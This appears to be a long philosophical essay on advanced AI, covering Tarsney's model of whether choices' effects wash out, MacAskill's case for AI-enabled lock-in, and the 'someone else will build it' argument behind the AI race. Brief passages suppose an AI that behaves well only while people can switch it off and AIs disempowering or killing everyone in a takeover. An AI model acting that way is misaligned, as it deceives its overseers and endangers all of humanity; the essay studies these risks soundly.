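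Critics can point out that today's models mostly do what their developers intended, which suggests that training shapes their goals at least roughly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in an AI that people can switch off is weak evidence of how an AI they can't switch off would behave. Present evidence fits both views, so Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty seems too strong, but their reply is a good reason not to be reassured by tests on weaker systems.

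The claim is also limited to "present methods", so human decisions could still change the outcome. Researchers might learn to give an AI the goals they intend, and the claim would not cover a superintelligence built that way. Its builder's intentions would then matter a great deal, because the AI would carry them out. Until then, anyone who accepts the argument has little reason to prefer one company to another, except that some may be more willing to stop.

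## Do the effects of a choice last or fade?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the effects of building a superintelligence will last forever, because nobody will be left to reverse them. The effects of most other choices seem to fade. For example, the Tokugawa shoguns held back guns in Japan for about two centuries, but it is hard to see much trace of their policy today.

Many people argue that, over thousands of years, wars, inventions and changes of mind will erase the effects of almost everything we do now. Those who raise this "washing-out objection" often make an exception for human extinction. MacAskill (2025) rejects the objection in *Better Futures* but states it carefully. By his definition, an action's effects have washed out by a certain time if the action makes no more than a negligible *predictable* difference to the value of anything afterwards.

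The difference a choice makes can end in two ways. Suppose a country abolishes slavery in 1800. The difference ends if a later government brings slavery back. It also ends in 1850 if the country would have abolished slavery then anyway, although the fifty years of freedom matter enormously to the people who had them. A choice has lasting effects only if the world tends to stay in the state the choice produced and would also have stayed in the alternative state.

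### Tarsney's model

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, turns this into a calculation. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future, which he takes to begin 1,000 years from now. His model has four parts:

- Somebody can act to raise the probability that the world will be in a target state when the far future begins. The increase is *p*. The target might be that an intelligent civilisation exists.
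- *v*(*t*) is how much better it is, in year *t* of the far future, for the world to be in that state than not.
- *Exogenous nullifying events* happen at an average rate of *r* a year. A negative one takes the world out of the target state, as a later catastrophe would. A positive one puts the world into it anyway, as another species would by building a civilisation after ours had died out. "Exogenous" means that the choice does not affect how likely these events are.
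- *T* is the time after which life is no longer possible.

After the first nullifying event of either kind, the state of the world no longer depends on the original choice. The chance that no such event has happened by year *t* is *e*^(−*rt*), so the expected value of the choice is

*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to *T*.

We multiply the extra value in each future year by the chance that the choice still makes a difference by then, add up the results for all the years, and multiply the total by *p*. The effect fades as it did for the country that kept changing its trade policy, with *r* in place of *a* + *b*.

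Tarsney calculates two versions. In the *steady state* version, people never leave the Solar System, so *v* stays the same every year for up to 500 million years. In the *cubic growth* version, they start settling other stars when the far future begins and spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of their civilisation grows with the number of stars in that volume.

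### What a million dollars might do

Tarsney imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to give away. Spending the money on vitamin A supplements in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. The philanthropist could instead pay for research that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction, for example from engineered diseases.

He chooses mostly pessimistic figures for the second option. He supposes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. This would take 10 million billion working hours, and a million dollars pays for about 20,000 of them, so *p* comes to one in 50 trillion. He also assumes that people on Earth will continue to enjoy about 6 billion years of healthy life each year.

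In the steady state version, each year of survival is worth 6 billion ÷ 50 trillion = 0.00012 healthy years to the philanthropist. The number of years that count is about 1/*r*, the average wait for the first nullifying event. If *r* is one in a million, the research is worth 0.00012 × 1,000,000 = 120 healthy years, far less than the vitamins. If *r* is one in 100 million, the research is worth about 12,000 healthy years (11,900 with the 500-million-year limit), slightly more than the vitamins.

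The table gives the expected years of healthy life from the research grant. The figures for settling the stars assume that an average star supports 300 million people.

| Yearly rate *r* | If people stay in the Solar System | If people settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | 474 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 11,900 | 4.5 quadrillion |

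The research beats the vitamins when *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about one event every 7,400 years, if people settle the stars. If they stay at home, *r* has to be below 0.000000012, or about one event every 83 million years. The right-hand column rises steeply at first because a tenfold fall in *r* makes the effect last ten times as long, and people can reach a thousand times as many stars in that time.

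These thresholds depend heavily on the other guesses. If a million dollars could reduce the risk by one in 10 billion, and a future civilisation in the Solar System were worth a hundred times as much as today's, the research would be the better choice even without space travel whenever *r* was below 0.006 a year.

Tarsney doesn't pick a value for *r*, but he thinks it is below 1 per cent a year for extinction and could be too small to matter for trillions of years. He expects a higher rate for reforms to institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo them, or achieve them if we fail. This difference in rates, which is one of degree, is the best reason for treating extinction as an exception.

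### When a tiny chance decides the answer

Uncertainty about *r* increases the share of an effect that we should expect to last. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent a year. At the average of about 0.5 per cent, less than 1 per cent of an effect would remain after 1,000 years. But nearly all of it would remain at the lower rate and almost none at the higher rate, so the expected share is about 50 per cent.

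Tarsney uses similar reasoning to show that the research grant can be worth more than the vitamins even if the conditions that favor it are very unlikely. Suppose we think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people ever settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. The grant is then worth at least 474,000 healthy years, 47 times as much as the vitamins.

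Nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million probability, and even in that scenario the money has only a one-in-50-trillion chance of making the difference. Many philosophers doubt that anyone should let such tiny chances decide what they do, a practice they call fanaticism, or *Pascalian* reasoning, after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God. Tarsney shares this worry but isn't sure it is correct. The probabilities are also extremely hard to estimate. One reviewer of his paper thought the chance that people will ever use most of the energy of whole stars might be as low as 1 in 10^1000.

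The warning is serious for someone with a million dollars, but weaker for a government or a leading AI company. If one of their decisions could change the probability of a catastrophe by a percentage point, *p* is no longer tiny, and the main question is whether the effect would last.

### Why the future might change less than the past

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that almost nothing people did in the past has had permanent effects, though he thinks some actions have, such as driving a species to extinction. He argues that even if the world has kept changing so far, it may not keep changing in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel is spinning and then settles in one slot.

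MacAskill thinks history has kept changing because rulers die, cannot determine what the next generation will value, and face rebellions, rivals and new inventions. Advanced AI could weaken or remove all these causes. In Tarsney's terms, he expects *r* to fall, and he describes seven ways this could happen.

*AI-enforced institutions.* Constitutions change partly because later judges and officials interpret them differently. A government could train an AI whose goal was to enforce a particular constitution, and give it control of robot police and soldiers. Officials could keep copies in many places in case of disaster, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Two countries could similarly enforce a treaty if each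 could inspect the other's AIs. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country could irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt it too.

Very long lives could make a dictator's choices last longer, since death has so far limited every dictatorship. If Stalin had been able to make a digital copy of his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That would have removed the risk of a successor with different ideas.

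Rulers can preserve their values after they die by choosing the values of their successors. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs and that their designers will choose their preferences. A population designed to approve of its government would not want to rebel, so the government would not need to spy on it.

This could also happen without a dictator. Moral views may improve partly because young people reject some of what their parents believed, and designers who gave every new mind the prevailing morality would stop that. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how social norms change in a population that uses AI frequently. They warn that values may lock in when AI alignment does not adapt as people's values change.

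People who can edit their own minds might make some of their beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of a doctrine whatever the evidence, and a party member could do the same to prove loyalty. People in power would then change their minds less often.

*Technological maturity.* New technologies such as the printing press have often destabilized those in power. Once people have discovered nearly everything, this will stop. Rulers with very capable AI would also make fewer mistakes and be better prepared for floods and epidemics.

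A world government, or one country much stronger than all the others, would have no serious rivals. Dafoe's mechanism relies on groups losing ground to competitors, so it would stop working. A world government could then keep an inefficient policy indefinitely.

*Strong defence.* If territory is much easier to defend than to conquer, rivals can coexist for ever without any of them gaining territory. MacAskill thinks this will probably be true of star systems. An attacker would have to cross several light years in plain view, and the defender could surround the system with dust, which would destroy a fast spacecraft. Whoever claimed the stars first might then keep them. He acknowledges that ideas could still spread between star systems, so this mechanism fixes ownership more firmly than beliefs.

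The mechanisms are much more powerful together than separately, because *r* is the sum of the rates of everything that could end a state of affairs. Suppose succession, rebellion, new technology and conquest each end a regime at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year. Then *r* is 2 per cent, and the regime lasts 50 years on average. Immortal rulers would eliminate succession, but this would reduce *r* only to 1.5 per cent and extend the average to 67 years. To last a million years on average, the regime would have to reduce the combined rate to one in a million a year, and overlooking a single cause would be enough to prevent this.

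### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A regime does not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. The decisive moment could come well before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent.

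The result depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power during the first 10 years, another 10 per cent during the next 20, and another during the next 40. Their yearly risk halves with each period, but they will still lose power eventually. They have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten such periods, which is about 10,000 years, and a 17 per cent chance of surviving seventeen, which is about 1.3 million. If the risk *per period* also halves, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. MacAskill notes that a state can last for ever only if its yearly risk falls faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is how long it has already lasted.

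He suggests that the American founders might be an example. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years, and would last far longer if the United States built advanced AI first and based AI-enforced institutions on them. The example depends on a generous description of what has lasted, since the original constitution protected slavery. It also depends on an AI race the founders could not have foreseen, so their influence would be partly luck.

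### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. MacAskill prefers this definition to one that requires change to be impossible, because a dictator who could change the constitution but never wants to would have much the same effect as a constitution that nobody could change.

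Under this definition, the world can keep changing after a lock-in. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change a great deal, but its dominance could still have ruled out many of the futures that were likely before. The definition has no sharp boundary, because "notable" and "non-trivial" are matters of degree.

MacAskill also expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance falls by a third if events this century shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction. The *expected* variance also falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything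 and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. MacAskill's estimate is compatible with both cases, and it is his personal judgement rather than the result of a model.

The estimate shows how lock-in differs from convergence. If all paths lead to roughly the same future, the variance is already small and little that happens this century will change the outcome. MacAskill thinks the variance is large now and will shrink as events rule out some possibilities. People living under an AI-enforced constitution in the year 3000 might be unable to change it, even though people in the twenty-first century could have chosen a different one.

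### Copies, constitutions and distant stars

MacAskill's argument relies on technology that nobody has built, which some of its supporters admit is a weakness. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* argues that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but calls its author's main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy".

The most convincing part of the case for lock-in is that an AI can be copied exactly. If ten data centres each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. But copying gives no protection against a flaw in the original, which every copy would share. Developers also cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend. If they gave an AI enforcer the wrong goals, its effects might still be permanent, but they would differ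 from what anyone wanted. Unreliable alignment is therefore a stronger reason not to plan a lock-in than to doubt that one will happen.

Enforcement is harder than copying because circumstances change. A constitution that nobody can amend may contain no answer to a problem its drafters never imagined. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel thinks a very rigid system might make extinction more likely for this reason, and he doubts that we could bind creative and intelligent descendants to our present values. MacAskill can reply that people could lock in a procedure for revising their values instead of the values themselves, which would be more flexible but make the results less predictable.

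Schwitzgebel also points out how quickly small risks accumulate. If the effects of a choice survive the next 10,000 years and then have a 1 per cent chance of washing out in each million years, they have a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. This is a strong argument against basing decisions on what will happen in a billion years. But on the same figures, the effects would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving the first million years, which is several times longer than our species has existed. Tarsney similarly concludes that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

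Space settlement makes it harder to keep everyone to the same rules. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a government on Earth might wait 100,000 years to learn of a rebellion on the far side, and its orders would take as long to arrive. Tarsney puts the number of stars in the galaxy at about 200 billion. If every star had a settlement with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of abandoning the original rules, about 200 settlements would do so every year.

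Whether this drift would undo the original choice depends on whether the rebels could conquer other settlements. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks, nobody could force the rebels to follow the old rules again, but the rebels could not conquer their neighbours either. After a million years, about 0.1 per cent of settlements would have abandoned the old rules. If attackers had the advantage, a few aggressive settlements might take over everything, and selection by competition would start again.

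Another objection is that effects may last but no one can predict them. Tarsney distinguishes the claim that we lack the *power* to make an important and lasting difference from the claim that we lack the *knowledge* to do so, and he finds the second much more plausible. Someone who knew the true probability of every consequence could make such a difference, for example by writing a book of instructions for the world's most important people, with enough new mathematical theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

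If the long-run effects of a choice are merely unknown, the future still depends on human decisions in ways that people cannot foresee. Although this ignorance does not make the options equivalent, it weakens the reasons for choosing one over another, especially when nobody can tell whether an option's effects will be good or bad.

Tarsney also mentions that civilisation might last while its quality keeps changing. If societies drift forever between good and terrible governments, preventing extinction has a permanent effect, but the good and the bad might roughly cancel out. He doubts they would cancel almost exactly, since that would be an improbable coincidence.

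### Is extinction an exception?

The view that only extinction has permanent effects assumes that nobody would replace us. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at about 50 per cent.

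If both chances were 50 per cent, our part of the universe would stay empty in only a quarter of the cases in which humanity died out. Preventing extinction would then do a quarter as much good for the far future as it first seemed to, provided the replacements were as good as us on average. MacAskill adds that whatever killed every human might also leave Earth much less habitable, which would make replacement less likely.

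Replacement is one of the positive nullifying events in Tarsney's model. He thinks new civilisations would arise no more than once in a million years on average, but even a much lower rate could matter. If people never leave the Solar System, the research grant beats the vitamins only when *r* is below one in 83 million. The chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone exceed that.

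Whether extinction is an exception depends on how we describe the outcome. If we die out, human beings will never exist again, because no other species will evolve into us. But whether some kind of civilisation exists depends much less on our survival, and many possible histories might lead to one.

An AI takeover fits the exception even less well. AIs that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build their own civilisation, so our part of the universe would not be empty. Anyone who considers this a disaster for the far future must think the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours, and would stay worse. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that judgement but refuse to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China. In both cases, an event this century would affect the quality of civilisation long afterwards, contrary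 to the washing-out objection.

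## Is "someone else will build it" a reason to build it?

An AI takeover could affect the world for millions of years, but a company that might cause one can still argue that its own decision hardly matters, because a rival would build much the same AI a little later. Sam Altman reasoned similarly in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

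The two men helped found OpenAI later that year. By 2023 they had fallen out, and Musk had started a rival company, xAI. Both still feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy (2023) reported that they were racing each other to build a superintelligence.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever I do.
2. If I stay out, I change only who builds it and when.
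3. So I may build it, or even should.

In step 3, "I may" is plausible if my choice makes no difference, but "I should" requires my choice to make a *good* difference, for example because I would be more careful than Google. Someone who defends "I should" this way can't also say that it hardly matters who builds AI.

"Inevitable", "permissible" and "desirable" are separate claims. Everyone's death is inevitable, but that doesn't make murder permissible or death desirable. It might be desirable for a billionaire's money to pay for vaccines, but most people think stealing the money would be wrong. Barnett and colleagues argue first that full automation is inevitable and then, in a separate section, that it is desirable, but they say little about whether it is permissible. Even a reader who accepts both conclusions could ask whether a company may impose a serious risk on people who never agreed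 to it.

### Glover's weapons scientist

The classic discussion of this excuse is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

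Glover notes that "someone else will do it" would excuse almost any wrong, because there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. He still finds the argument hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone.

Some people who say that their choice makes no difference mean only that the difference is small. Glover imagines a village where 100 people are sitting down to lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they come back feeling guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each concludes that he has harmed no one, because nobody could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

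Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, we should count each person as causing a share of it, here one hundredth. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*. It doesn't apply to elections, where one vote either decides the result or changes nothing. AI research seems more like the bean example, since most useful work brings the technology slightly closer. If a hundred equally useful engineers together bring advanced AI forward by three months, each accounts for about a day of that.

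Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to dividing up harm like this. Belonging to a group that causes harm doesn't show that my own act had any effect, and consequentialists judge acts by their effects. But he thinks such acts do make a difference. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25 and reorders whenever it has sold a crate. Each customer has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. Similarly, an engineer may have a small chance of making a discovery that brings AI forward by months. Kagan's reply is better than Glover's division of harm into shares, because it depends on what the person changes.

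Neither reply deals with replacement. If the weapons scientist refuses and someone equally good takes the job, the laboratory will produce just as much. Glover responds by looking at side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere that the other applicants might not have chosen to do. Refusing on principle may make the job slightly less respectable, and it leaves him free to campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and work as slowly as he can, but he would have to lie constantly, and the habit could spread to the rest of his life.

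These considerations apply fairly directly to AI researchers. But Glover admits they don't always settle the matter, and may be too weak in the case of an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers.

### What if everyone said that?

Glover rejects the common objection that asks what would happen if everyone reasoned as the scientist does. His reason, which he takes from the philosopher David Lyons, is that a fair description of the scientist's act must include the fact that an equally able person would otherwise take the job. If everyone *in that situation* took the job, there would again be no more weapons than before.

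Advice that ignores what other people will do can also be terrible. It might be best if every country disarmed, but a country that disarmed alone could be destroyed. Amodei has a similar worry about an American pause in AI.

It is better to treat whether someone else will build it as a question of fact. In the AI race, the people who say "someone else will build it" are often each other's "someone else". Google was the rival in Altman's email. Eight years later, Musk was trying to catch up with OpenAI, which was a rival partly because he had helped Altman start it. Each company can be right that the others will continue if it stops, even though no rival outside the group is forcing the companies as a whole to continue.

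Fairness might also count against joining in. Glover doubts that not voting is unfair, because someone who stays at home doesn't burden other voters in the way that someone who stops pushing a stalled car burdens the others pushing it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, replies that people who care about fairness may object to someone not doing their part even if this burdens nobody else. If most AI companies kept to an agreed limit, a company that ignored it could be acting unfairly even if its breach did no measurable harm.

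MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, which leaves room for others. Some people think it is wrong to take part in certain projects whatever the result. Glover is sceptical of this, because people who refuse may protect their own moral purity at others' expense. In a story by Bernard Williams, soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Glover thinks the traveller should accept.

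An AI company that compares itself to the traveller would first have to show that it is safer than the rival it replaces. Both take part in something terrible that others would do anyway, but the traveller saves nineteen people by doing so, while a company that merely takes a rival's place saves nobody.

### Who would replace you?

People often overestimate how completely someone else would take their place. The simplest way to estimate your effect is to compare yourself with whoever would have had your job. Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that the effects continue beyond that person. Suppose a researcher leaves medicine for an AI company. The applicant who would have got the job may join a rival AI company instead. AI would then have one more researcher and medicine one fewer, even though the first company would have filled the post anyway.

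The organisation 80,000 Hours came to think it had put too much weight on replaceability. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it warned that people need a much more detailed analysis before they can be confident that being replaceable makes their impact small. It added that someone who is a good fit for a job is probably not especially replaceable. That seems particularly true of leading AI researchers, since Meta reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars.

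### What one firm still changes

Companies, too, are only partly replaceable. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that others will build advanced AI if a certain firm stays out. The firm's entry can then raise the chance that anyone builds it by at most five percentage points. If the firm would succeed in 40 per cent of the cases where everyone else fails, its entry raises that chance to 97 per cent. Suppose its entry also makes advanced AI arrive three months earlier and gives the firm a 20 per cent chance of finishing first.

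How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 8 billion people, if others build it on their own schedule. If it arrived three months earlier, the risk would rise by a quarter of a percentage point because researchers would have less time to make it safe. Suppose also that the firm's design carries two percentage points less risk than its rivals' designs.

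| What the firm changes | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone builds it | 2% × 10% | +0.20 points | +16 million |
| When it arrives | 95% × 0.25 points | +0.24 points | +19 million |
| Whose design comes first | 20% × 2 points | −0.40 points | −32 million |
| **Total** | | **+0.04 points** | **+3 million** |

The inputs are invented, but the example shows why a small change in probability can be important. The firm raises the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 2,700, but this is equivalent to 3 million deaths when averaged over outcomes in which either everyone dies or nobody does.

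The total also depends heavily on how safe the firm's design is. If the design is safer by three points instead of two, entering the race saves 13 million lives on average. If it is no safer, entering causes 35 million more deaths on average. The firm therefore needs good evidence about its design's safety, but it has an obvious motive to exaggerate that safety.

Even if rivals were certain to build advanced AI, only the first row would disappear. The effect of timing would grow slightly, and the effect of design would stay the same. So step 1 of the argument can be true without determining whether the firm should join.

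### Recruiting for the inevitable

Barnett and colleagues' essay ends with an advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago thinks this shows they don't truly believe the outcome is inevitable, because people who did would have no need to do anything about it. He compares them to Karl Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to encourage it, and to John Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save but never stopped preaching.

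A company that calls a technology inevitable is not necessarily being inconsistent when it recruits people to build it. Calvin thought that preaching was the usual means by which God called the people he had chosen. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Both views resemble Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument, that the doctor's visit may be fated along with the recovery. A company can also recruit because it wants the profits from a technology that would be built anyway.

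Drago's charge is more convincing as a warning about motives. He argues that AI companies are short of talent, so Mechanize benefits if engineers think refusing to help would be pointless. He also thinks belief in inevitability excuses people too easily, and compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". His charge is partly unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who also defend automation on its merits, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a job only because somebody else would.

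Mechanize says it recruits because hastening automation brings the benefits sooner. Barnett and colleagues expect great wealth and medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, bringing it forward by three months would save 1.5 million lives.

That answer is a large concession. If three months is worth 1.5 million lives, then people have an enormously important choice about timing, yet Barnett and colleagues treat delay as minor when they write that people who try to block a technology can "only delay the inevitable". Those who want to slow AI down have the same kind of influence as those who want to speed it up, so the argument becomes about which change would be better rather than whether anyone can change events.

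On the earlier assumptions, hastening AI looks like a mistake. If AI is certain to arrive, losing three months of preparation adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance that 8 billion people die, which is equivalent to 20 million deaths. Hastening would save lives on balance only if an extra year of preparation reduced the risk by less than 0.075 percentage points. That threshold would rise only to 0.75 points even if advanced AI ended *all* deaths as soon as it arrived. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that extra time would hardly reduce it, can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Either conclusion has to be justified by an argument about risk, not just by the claim that AI is inevitable.

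### Can the belief make itself true?

Suppose ten firms could try to build advanced AI by a certain date, and each that tries has an independent 20 per cent chance of success. Each firm would prefer that nobody built it, but will try if it thinks others probably will.

If all ten firms expect a race, they all try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent. Each firm can correctly say that the chance would still be 87 per cent without it. If all ten expect restraint, nobody tries and the chance is zero. Either expectation would turn out to be accurate, so correctly predicting a race would not show that it had to happen.

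Real firms also want the profits, so many would try even if they expected no competition. Belief in inevitability could still help by attracting money and staff. *The Compulsory Imaginary* draws on sociologists who study how promising a technology can bring in the investment, talent and legitimacy needed to fulfil the promise. It examines two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and identifies four moves that they share:

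- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then makes sweeping predictions.
- The arrival of advanced AI appears as the next stage of history.
- The writer admits that there are risks, but they hardly affect the forecast.
- The writer's company seems necessary to the future, though the essay barely mentions it as a business.

Altman writes of a "path to the Intelligence Age", which suggests that the destination exists whether or not anyone decides to go there. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, but he also predicts that human lifespans may double.

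The two essays are similar in these respects, but the case for inevitability is weaker in Amodei's. He says humanity was heading towards democracy and the rule of law "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". *The Compulsory Imaginary* acknowledges that its method cannot establish whether readers believed the essays, so it is evidence of how two company heads presented AI, not of the essays' effects.

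In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied what lawmakers said at six hearings on AI oversight, which a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and which produced 15 hours of recorded testimony. She grouped statements into broad themes, and three came up often: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it to protect American values. She counts 21 witnesses when describing her method but later says that ten of sixteen came from the technology industry, so the industry's exact share is unclear.

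Leach thinks senators took the idea of inevitability from the industry. Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and William Dally of Nvidia said it was already out. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker wasn't repeating Dally. He may have heard the phrase from someone else in the industry, or used it because it is a common expression.

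Her best example from the industry is Altman's testimony. He contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people had time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that both options assume OpenAI will build it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal told the second hearing that he didn't expect a pause in AI development, and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability made Blumenthal unwilling to consider slowing AI down or limiting the companies' power. This goes too far, because Blumenthal could doubt that a pause would happen and still want strict rules. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models.

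Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's position, since witnesses described AI as unstoppable but warned that regulation could stop innovation. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that regulation would stop only American companies. But that is a claim about who builds AI, and it gives Congress a reason to seek an international agreement as well as a reason to do nothing.

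Neither study can show that talk of inevitability changed what anyone did. Wanting to build AI might instead lead people to believe it is inevitable, or real competition might cause both the belief and the building. Altman's 2015 email is slightly better evidence, because he gave inevitability as a reason when proposing a new project, but people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing the argument to a random half of a group of engineers or legislators, then comparing the two halves' willingness to join an AI company or vote for a limit.

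### Does determinist talk make people give up?

Some critics object to this kind of talk even without such a test. Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that these critics think describing advanced AI as simply coming, with certain properties, deprives citizens of the power to imagine it differently.

Dafoe replies that giving people a naive picture of what they can change does not help them. Where competition or some other structure counteracts every effort, campaigners may work hard and achieve nothing. He would rather they put their energy where it will have a lasting effect.

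He doesn't conclude that individuals are powerless. He told 80,000 Hours that in crises and other pivotal moments, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. This was one of his reasons for joining Google DeepMind, where he could advise its leaders. (It is also a convenient view for someone who works there.)

The critics are right that it is discouraging, and usually false, to tell people that nothing they do can affect AI. But some of the pressures to build it are real, and people who want to change the outcome need to know about them. In the example with ten firms, campaigners who persuade one firm to quit reduce the chance of advanced AI from 89 to 87 per cent. If they win a rule that cuts every firm's chance of success from 20 to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to 40 per cent. Campaigners might spend years trying to persuade one firm to quit if they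 ignored competition, and they would never seek the rule if they thought AI was inevitable.

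## Choosing about advanced AI when the outcome may be fixed

Most people who make decisions about advanced AI don't know how much those decisions can change. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) thinks nobody can know, and that this is no reason to hold back. He wrote soon after ChatGPT became popular, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of the long-run effects, and nobody can foresee AI's.
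2. Every specific forecast about AI is therefore improbable, including the forecast that it will kill everyone.
3. The long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
4. AI could bring immense benefits, and if Americans wait, China may lead instead.
5. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen supports AI safety research and has funded some of it. He accepts that printing contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would keep the printing press.

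His claim about foresight is too strong, because people have sometimes foreseen one important effect of a technology. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal could warm the planet, though he expected the warming to be slow and mostly welcome. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter warning that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. These predictions could have helped a government make decisions about coal or uranium, even though neither man could have described the world of 2026.

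### Does not knowing make us safe?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but few people would find that reassuring.

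Alexander considers three ways to defend Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that new inventions have never killed everyone, so the risk is low until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander answers that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species replaced an older one, which would suggest a risk near 100 per cent. Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, but Alexander replies that any outcome can be made to look unlikely by listing enough alternatives. Or Cowen might be assuming that anything unproven is false. Alexander compares this to doctors who assumed early in 2020 that the new coronavirus did not spread between people, because nobody had studied the question.

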